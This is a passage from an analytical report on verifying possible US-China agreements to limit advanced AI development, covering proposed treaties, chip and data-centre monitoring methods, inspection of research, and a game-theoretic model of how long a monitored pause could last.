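The result would be different if the tools improved detection more than they improved spying. If exposure were 1.8 instead of 2.5, the state would still hand over everything and the inspectors would be better off. Daley claims only that a stronger monitor can make agreement harder, and nobody has yet measured which effect is larger for AI.

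Opponents of an agreement would find plenty to dispute in the threshold. Negotiators would have to decide how large a hidden run the system must catch, with what probability and how soon, and how to count a run that several companies share. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be attempts to block the agreement, as happened when underground cavities came up in the test ban talks.

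Those talks also suggest that demands do not always rise, since the United States asked for fewer inspections after better evidence on Soviet earthquakes reduced its doubts. Daley's cycle is a plausible forecast, but there is no direct evidence for it because no government has yet negotiated an AI agreement of this kind.

### The case for refusing any agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply Colin Gray's argument to AI. They think the United States and China want incompatible world orders and that AI is a means to achieve them. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, with the Communist Party making sure that Chinese companies did not comply while American courts forced American companies to do so. They also think China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so an agreement that slowed everyone down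 would help it catch up.

Their technical argument is that inspectors would have nothing to count. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with an email fraud at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They consider computing time, engineering talent and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) equally unsuited to inspection or limits. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that contains these technical claims, from ideas that one of them developed in conversation with it.)

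This argument is strong against an agreement on how states use AI, but weaker against the reference agreement, which covers large training runs and therefore large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. Dodge and Hochberg themselves call hardware the most visible point of control, and they want the United States to deny China advanced chips, including those already in circulation. A government that could track chips well enough to enforce such a policy would have much of what it needed to verify declarations.

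Their evidence of smuggling includes the fraud charges Singapore brought against three men in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would fill two data centres of the size in the example above. Untraced chips make it hard to confirm that a first inventory is honest, but they also weaken the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer.

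The political argument partly depends on the technical one. A government that expects its rival to cheat normally has a reason to demand inspectors, and a reason to refuse any agreement only if the inspectors would fail. But even good inspection would not answer Dodge and Hochberg's second objection, which is that if the United States really is ahead, American laboratories have more to reveal than Chinese ones, so equal access would benefit China more.

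### What nuclear treaties managed

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, an early paper from 2023, Mauricio Baker reached a more hopeful conclusion. Baker considered rules on training AI with thousands of specialised chips, verified through mechanisms built into the chips, and compared the likely obstacles with those nuclear negotiators had faced.

- **Secrecy.** Governments might have to disclose where their data centres are. Nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
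- **Cost.** By Baker's rough estimate, inspections would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less, counting interruptions to work at the sites.
- **Lack of precedent.** Every one of the strongest nuclear systems replaced a weaker one. Washington and Moscow, for instance, inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones.

The conclusion depends on preparation. Baker wanted engineers to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they compute, and governments to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly if the political will appeared. Without this work, Baker expected worse difficulties than nuclear negotiators had faced.

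Two years later, much of the preparation had still not happened. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable government, and they thought the most relevant estimate was two to five more years of development. Until then, they wanted inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips. An agreement signed soon would therefore probably be more intrusive than the one Baker had in mind.

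The nuclear comparison is also better evidence of how secrecy affects tolerance for inspection than of how stakes do. The missile treaties show that rivals will let inspectors into very sensitive places if the inspectors need only one simple fact, such as the length of a missile stage. But a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war between countries with submarines at sea. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other, and that a race for a lasting monopoly in AI might offer no such basis for restraint.

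### Human survival as a reason to accept inspectors

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want strict verification because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. They want to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of more than 16 H100s (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored building.

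They accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but call their measures "proportionate to the risks". They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these measures. They say both sides would lose a race to superintelligence, so cheating only appears to offer a reward.

If they are right, the stakes of cheating would be high in the sense that a violation would do enormous harm, but low in the sense that a government that understood the danger would have little temptation to commit one, since its own people would die too. An AI treaty would then resemble the one on Antarctica, because hardly anyone would want to break it. But a government that believed its own scientists could control a superintelligence might expect a lasting advantage over every rival, which would tempt it to cheat. Governments also cannot be sure what their rivals believe. Scher and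 colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

The draft relies partly on challenge inspections, which Scher and colleagues modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its terms are stricter than the Convention's in some ways and much weaker in another.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft superintelligence treaty |
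| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop an inspection | 31 of the 41 council members, without the accuser or the accused | Any one member of the council, which at first consists of the United States and China |
| Access to an undeclared site | 108 hours after inspectors land | 24 hours after the council calls for the inspection |
| Searches at the exits | Vehicles, but not private cars or people | Vehicles and people |
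| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each country |

Under this draft, the United States and China would each need the other's consent to inspect a suspected hidden training run on the other's territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. Monitoring of declared data centres would continue without such consent, but challenge inspections exist mainly to find undeclared ones. The veto may be realistic, since neither country is likely to sign without one. But it gives them more protection from surprise inspection than the chemical weapons treaty gives its members, even though the draft assumes the highest possible stakes.

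The draft offers much less protection for secrets. Inspectors on a challenge inspection should pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the treaty's technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, and may not "filter or withhold information" from them. Scher and colleagues want this so that each power can reach its own judgement. After the American use of UNSCOM in Iraq, a government might reasonably fear that its rival's intelligence services would read every report.

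### From monitoring chips to monitoring researchers

A limit based on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below the threshold in the example. The two governments could keep lowering the threshold, which would bring many more data centres under inspection, or they could restrict research that makes training more efficient, as the draft treaty does.

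Research is much harder to find than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the number the draft treaty would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such group of chips in the world.

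Inspectors would therefore have to watch people and organisations as well as chips. Scher lists 28 possible measures, a few of which help to prevent violations without verifying anything. For companies that declare themselves, the measures include:

- auditors who work in the company full time
- AI systems that review all its code for forbidden research
- software that records what researchers do on their work computers
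- advance review of research plans, and review of results before publication
- secure workplaces where researchers may not bring personal devices

To find secret projects, inspectors might interview researchers and officials, and search homes, files and computers under international warrants. Scher also suggests lie detector tests, while noting that scientists have not established their reliability.

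This access goes well beyond what the reference agreement requires. Records of chip use mostly show what a laboratory has already done, whereas research plans and private notes show what it may do next, including ideas that would give a rival a lead if leaked. More people would also come under suspicion. Scher thinks the relevant researchers number in the thousands or tens of thousands. If interviews and tests wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 10,000 honest researchers, inspectors would have to investigate 500 innocent people. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression, which would harm citizens more than the state that agreed to inspection.

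The task is easier because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its results. If it used a monitored data centre, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar methods in its code. A legal ban would also drive away most companies and investors. Scher guesses that effort on this research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

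If AI could do research by itself, a hidden project would need chips but few human experts, so fewer people might report it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of verification and is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban on research. Such a ban is the best example of the verification paradox in AI, because it might be essential to a lasting halt but would require the most exposure.

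### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The agreements the United States and China have reached are far more modest. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions inspection.

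Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But when the channel was announced, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. A government could apparently stay silent about an accident without breaking any rule.

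*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) finds that the September arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, meaning that they are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding. The arrangements do not require either country to declare its training runs, so they fall well short of even the reference agreement.

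In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 China said in its account of the White House meeting that AI "must be kept under human control". After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A week later neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

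None of these reports mentions either government proposing inspections, so the talks don't show that one side asked for access and the other refused. The human control pledge would be harder to verify than a declaration of training runs. Inspectors would have to see how commanders use AI in real operations, including how long an officer spends on a computer's recommendation before approving it. Few military records are more sensitive. Even with access to them, inspectors might have to accept that an officer who approved every recommendation within seconds counts as a human involved in the decision.

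## Whether limited-disclosure monitoring can support an AI agreement

If inspectors could learn whether a data centre was keeping an agreement and nothing else, its owner would have much less reason to keep them out. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, rivals could then reach a deal even if cheating was very tempting. Several groups are trying to design such limited-disclosure monitoring for AI. Even if they succeed, the monitoring will have to cost less than the agreement is worth and expose a violation while the other side can still respond.

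### Six layers of monitoring

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of monitoring for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They divide the inspectors' job into four tasks:

- confirm that declared work took place as described
- test whether that work followed the rules
- check that known data centres did no large undeclared work
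- check that nobody has a large hidden data centre

Each layer is a set of methods that could in principle do all four tasks, so one layer can back up another.

| Layer | What it would show | What would stay hidden | State in July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Which code and data produced a model or its answers | The code, data and model, because an approved program reports only the result | A limited open-source version; existing chips probably not secure enough |
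| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The traffic itself, which trusted computers would analyse | No complete method of analysis; the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips did | The code, data and model, which trusted computers would check | Unsolved technical problems; sensors and trusted computers still needed |
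| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Anything outside a narrow, agreed set of questions | Long use in other fields; effectiveness here unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Anything outside a narrow, agreed set of questions | Long use in other fields; effectiveness here unclear |
| National intelligence | Whatever a spy agency can find | Only what the other state manages to protect | Long use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

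In the first three layers, the inspected state gives its most sensitive data to a machine instead of a person. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest putting a small group of computers in a building that both sides guard. The inspecting state would supply and run the computers, while the inspected state would control everything that left the building. The computers could repeat a randomly chosen piece of a training run and report only whether the results matched. The scanner that measured missile stages at Votkinsk worked similarly.

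Some of this technology already exists. In a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute tested an AI system's safety confidentially. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would withstand a determined government. Replacing 4 million H100 chips, at about $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues outlined plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but many of the devices had not been built or had never faced a serious attempt to break them.

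*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready. Software has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the data centre's operator cooperated. Chips that reliably count their own operations for inspectors do not yet exist even as working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so an agreement that depended on them would have to wait five and a half to eight years.

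Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner. OpenAI lists 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind lists 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project might involve many people who could report it, at least until AI does more of the research. These methods also reveal little sensitive information if inspectors ask only narrow questions about compliance, though Scher's proposals for monitoring research would reveal much more.

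Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest task. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation in three of the four tasks but 20 per cent in the fourth, their chance of catching a well-informed violator would be about 20 per cent.

### Fingerprints of a data centre's traffic

A monitoring device needs a processor, and rival governments may not agree on who should make it. The host may suspect that a foreign chip is spying, while the inspecting state may suspect that the host's chip is reporting false data. No single known method can establish that a chip has no hidden functions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that does not require either side to trust the other's processors.

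The device sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, and the system works roughly as follows.

1. A processor turns each batch of data entering or leaving into a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. The same data always produce the same hash, and changed data produce a different one. With large enough batches, nobody can work out the data from the hash.
2. The device sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. A glass splitter divides the light in the outgoing cable and gives the host an identical copy, so the host can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
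3. The host stores the original data.
4. The inspecting state later picks some of the hashes. The host must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks whether it produces the same hash.

The host cannot rewrite its records afterwards, because the new version would not match the hash. When the device needs a random number, both sides contribute to it, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's.

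The inspecting state would learn whether the sampled records were accurate without seeing customers' questions, the answers or the model. It might still learn how busy the data centre was from the number of hashes, the kind of bare total Daley warned about.

Inspectors would need to check only a small part of the traffic. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host of a site with 100,000 chips would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

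Most of the components have worked well in other uses. Stock exchanges use similar equipment to record trades, and engineers have built devices that process network traffic at the necessary speeds. But Cankaya and colleagues had only a design and a slow software simulation, and had not tested the whole device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, and they acknowledge that some gaps remain.

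The design mainly concerns data centres that answer customers' requests, while Daley's reference agreement covers training runs. The design also establishes only what work took place. Determining whether the agreement allowed that work would require a separate test.

### Inspectors and switched-off chips

Physical inspection needs less new technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI, seven of which include inspectors at data centres. Inspectors can count the chips, compare a building with its declared design and check that cameras and seals are intact. They learn how many chips there are and where, but they do not need to read any code or see a model.

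If nobody trusts the monitoring of working chips, inspectors can instead confirm that the chips are off, which reveals almost nothing about a laboratory's methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes this as a last resort, in which states cut the power or disconnect the chips and let a rival's inspectors check. But chips that are off cannot serve customers, so using the method that best protects secrets means losing the income from existing AI systems.

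Koopmanschap and Barten expect this fallback to work at any declared site, but they considered only whether it was technically possible, not whether governments would accept it. Military data centres would again be the hardest cases. Barnett notes that even a government with nothing to hide there would have to convince its rivals that it was hiding nothing.

Inspections would probably also have to spread to smaller sites as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain each year, but Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 170 of the same chips a year later.

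Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as sites get smaller. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, gives the location of 15 per cent of the chips. Very few companies make these chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. They would then have to search mainly for chips sold before the agreement began.

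Limited-disclosure devices help least with finding undeclared data centres. Two governments can agree to install a fingerprinting device at a declared data centre, but inspectors looking for undeclared ones need access to buildings that may have nothing to do with AI and may hold other secrets.

### A response window that shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models how quickly inspectors would have to find a violation and how much monitoring governments would pay for. In the model, two countries agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. One country is six months behind the other.

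If the trailing country secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. It needs more than six months because 81 per cent of its progress at first comes from the leader's ideas, and it has less to learn from them as the gap closes. The leader's response window is therefore 12 months, within which it must discover the violation and restart its own work.

The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries obey. Neither improves its AI, but both keep installing chips, and under the model's assumptions their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore goes faster. By month 12 the window is 8.6 months, and by month 24 it is 5.7. An inspection system that needs ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

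More evenly matched countries need more monitoring, because the one behind can catch up sooner. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### What a pause needs and what it can afford

In Gan's model, a country that considers cheating compares a certain benefit from the pause with a gamble. The model uses the following symbols:

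- C is the value to a country of a pause that both sides keep.
- T is the value of cheating when the other side does not respond in time.
- R is the value of an open race between the two.
- w is the response window in months.
- m is the amount of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that it would expose a continuing violation.
- "Cost" is what each country pays for one unit of m.

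The chance that a cheat escapes discovery for the whole window is e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. A cheat who escapes gets T, and one who does not gets R, because the other side restarts its programme. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the monitoring needed. Without an agreement each country would get R, so neither will spend more than C − R on monitoring. The most they will accept is

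m ≤ (C − R)/cost

Gan's main example sets C at 2.5, T at 3.2, R at 1.0 and the cost at 27. The countries will then accept monitoring of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The logarithm of 2.2/1.5 is 0.383, so the window must be at least 6.89 months to keep the monitoring needed within that limit.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed | Most that the countries accept |
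| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden would exceed the value of the pause to either country. If restarting takes two months, monitoring reaches this limit in month 10.9.

Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the required window to 3.45 months, which lets the countries sustain the pause through month 31.8. The model stops there because the remaining 4.2 months of the pause are too short for a cheating country to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. Doubling the cost raises the required window to almost 14 months, so the pause cannot begin.

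Monitoring that is strong enough to deter cheating may still be far too weak to reassure others. At the start of the pause, the minimum amount needed for deterrence gives only a 32 per cent chance of exposing a violation within 12 months. That is enough to deter cheating in the model because a country that cheats risks losing a valuable agreement. But a legislature might insist on a 90 per cent chance, which would require about 0.19 units of monitoring, roughly three and a half times what either country would accept. Negotiators in the test ban talks had a similar disagreement over how much certainty was enough.

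### Winning control and staying alive

The values of C, T and R depend on what the two countries have at stake. Gan divides this into Y, the value of surviving, and Z, the extra value of controlling the most advanced AI. In the main example Y is 1 and Z is 4, and each country expects half of the control unless one of them cheats successfully. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if neither country develops more capable AI, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs 0.8, while pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore

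C = 0.9(Y + Z/2) − 0.2

T = 0.8(Y + Z) − 0.8

R = 0.6(Y + Z/2) − 0.8

S = 0.8Y − 0.2

S is what a country gets if it keeps waiting while its rival pulls ahead. The temptation to cheat is T − C, and the harm from undetected cheating is C − S.

The first row of the next table describes Gan's own example. The other rows were calculated for this report by putting different values of Y and Z into Gan's formulas and leaving everything else unchanged.

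| Stakes | Temptation to cheat | Harm from undetected cheating | Gain from the pause (C − R) | Window needed in months | Pause lasts until about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y = 1, Z = 4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 6.9 | Month 19 |
| Y = 1, Z = 8 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 8.9 | Month 11 |
| Y = 2, Z = 4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.3 | Month 31 |
| Y = 2, Z = 8 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 6.8 | Month 19 |

Doubling the value of control triples the temptation to cheat. It also makes the pause more valuable, so the countries will accept 40 per cent more monitoring, but they need about 80 per cent more. Doubling the value of survival makes cheating less tempting, because a country that cheats raises the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent and now has more to lose. It also gives both countries more reason to accept monitoring.

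If both values double, the temptation to cheat is nearly three times as large as in Gan's example, but the pause is also worth more, so it lasts about as long. Higher stakes can therefore hinder an agreement if they mainly raise what one country could win from the other, or help it if they mainly raise what both could lose.

Once Y reaches 3, however, a country that discovers cheating does no better by restarting its own programme than by waiting, because a two-sided race doubles the risk of catastrophe. Its threat to respond is no longer believable, so no amount of monitoring will deter cheating.

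Gan finds the same problem when the game uses the much higher risks from the paper's simulation of AI development, where 80 per cent of races end in catastrophe. The leader then prefers waiting to racing until about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive. The pause is workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. People who think AI could kill everyone therefore cannot assume the danger alone would keep an agreement together.

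### Secrets and the price of monitoring

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations and says that no evidence guides the values of Y and Z. The model also treats a country as having lost its position once its rival overtakes it, even though in the simulation a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months would still be the first to reach the most advanced level of AI. The shrinking window is a more robust result, since it appears in every variation Gan tried that gave the countries any time to respond.

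Monitoring in the model also never raises a false alarm. In O'Neill's example, half of a good system's alarms were false, and a country that restarted its programme after a false one would destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping.

Gan's model includes the expense of monitoring, such as equipment and staff, but leaves out the harm from exposed secrets, which is its most important omission for tolerance of inspection. Coe and Vaynman made nearly the opposite choice, counting that harm and neglecting the expense of inspection. Gan's model shows that even monitoring that reveals only compliance can be too expensive, but its dates depend on the assumption that no government minds what the monitors see.

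A simple way to account for disclosure is to add the value of the exposed secrets to the cost of monitoring. If each unit of monitoring costs 27 to run and exposes secrets worth 27, the total is 54, double Gan's figure, and the pause cannot begin. If better AI tools halve the running cost to 13.5 but expose secrets worth another 13.5, the total returns to 27, and the limit moves back from month 31.8 to month 18.9. Lower running costs therefore make the pause last longer only if the added disclosure is worth less than the savings.

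The exposure would also grow during the pause. By month 18 the countries need about 70 per cent more monitoring than at the start, and if each unit of monitoring reveals something, they must accept that much more disclosure. Gan suggests that the pause could last until month 25.5 if both countries also agreed to do the same safety research. But inspectors would then have to check research programmes, which are harder to examine without learning their contents.

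Leaked secrets could shorten the response window. In the model, the trailing country makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and halving the rate at which it learns would extend its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Inspections that exposed the leader's methods would shorten that time, so the leader would need even more monitoring to protect itself. In the model, both countries must accept the same amount of monitoring, and the one with more valuable secrets would usually reach its limit first.
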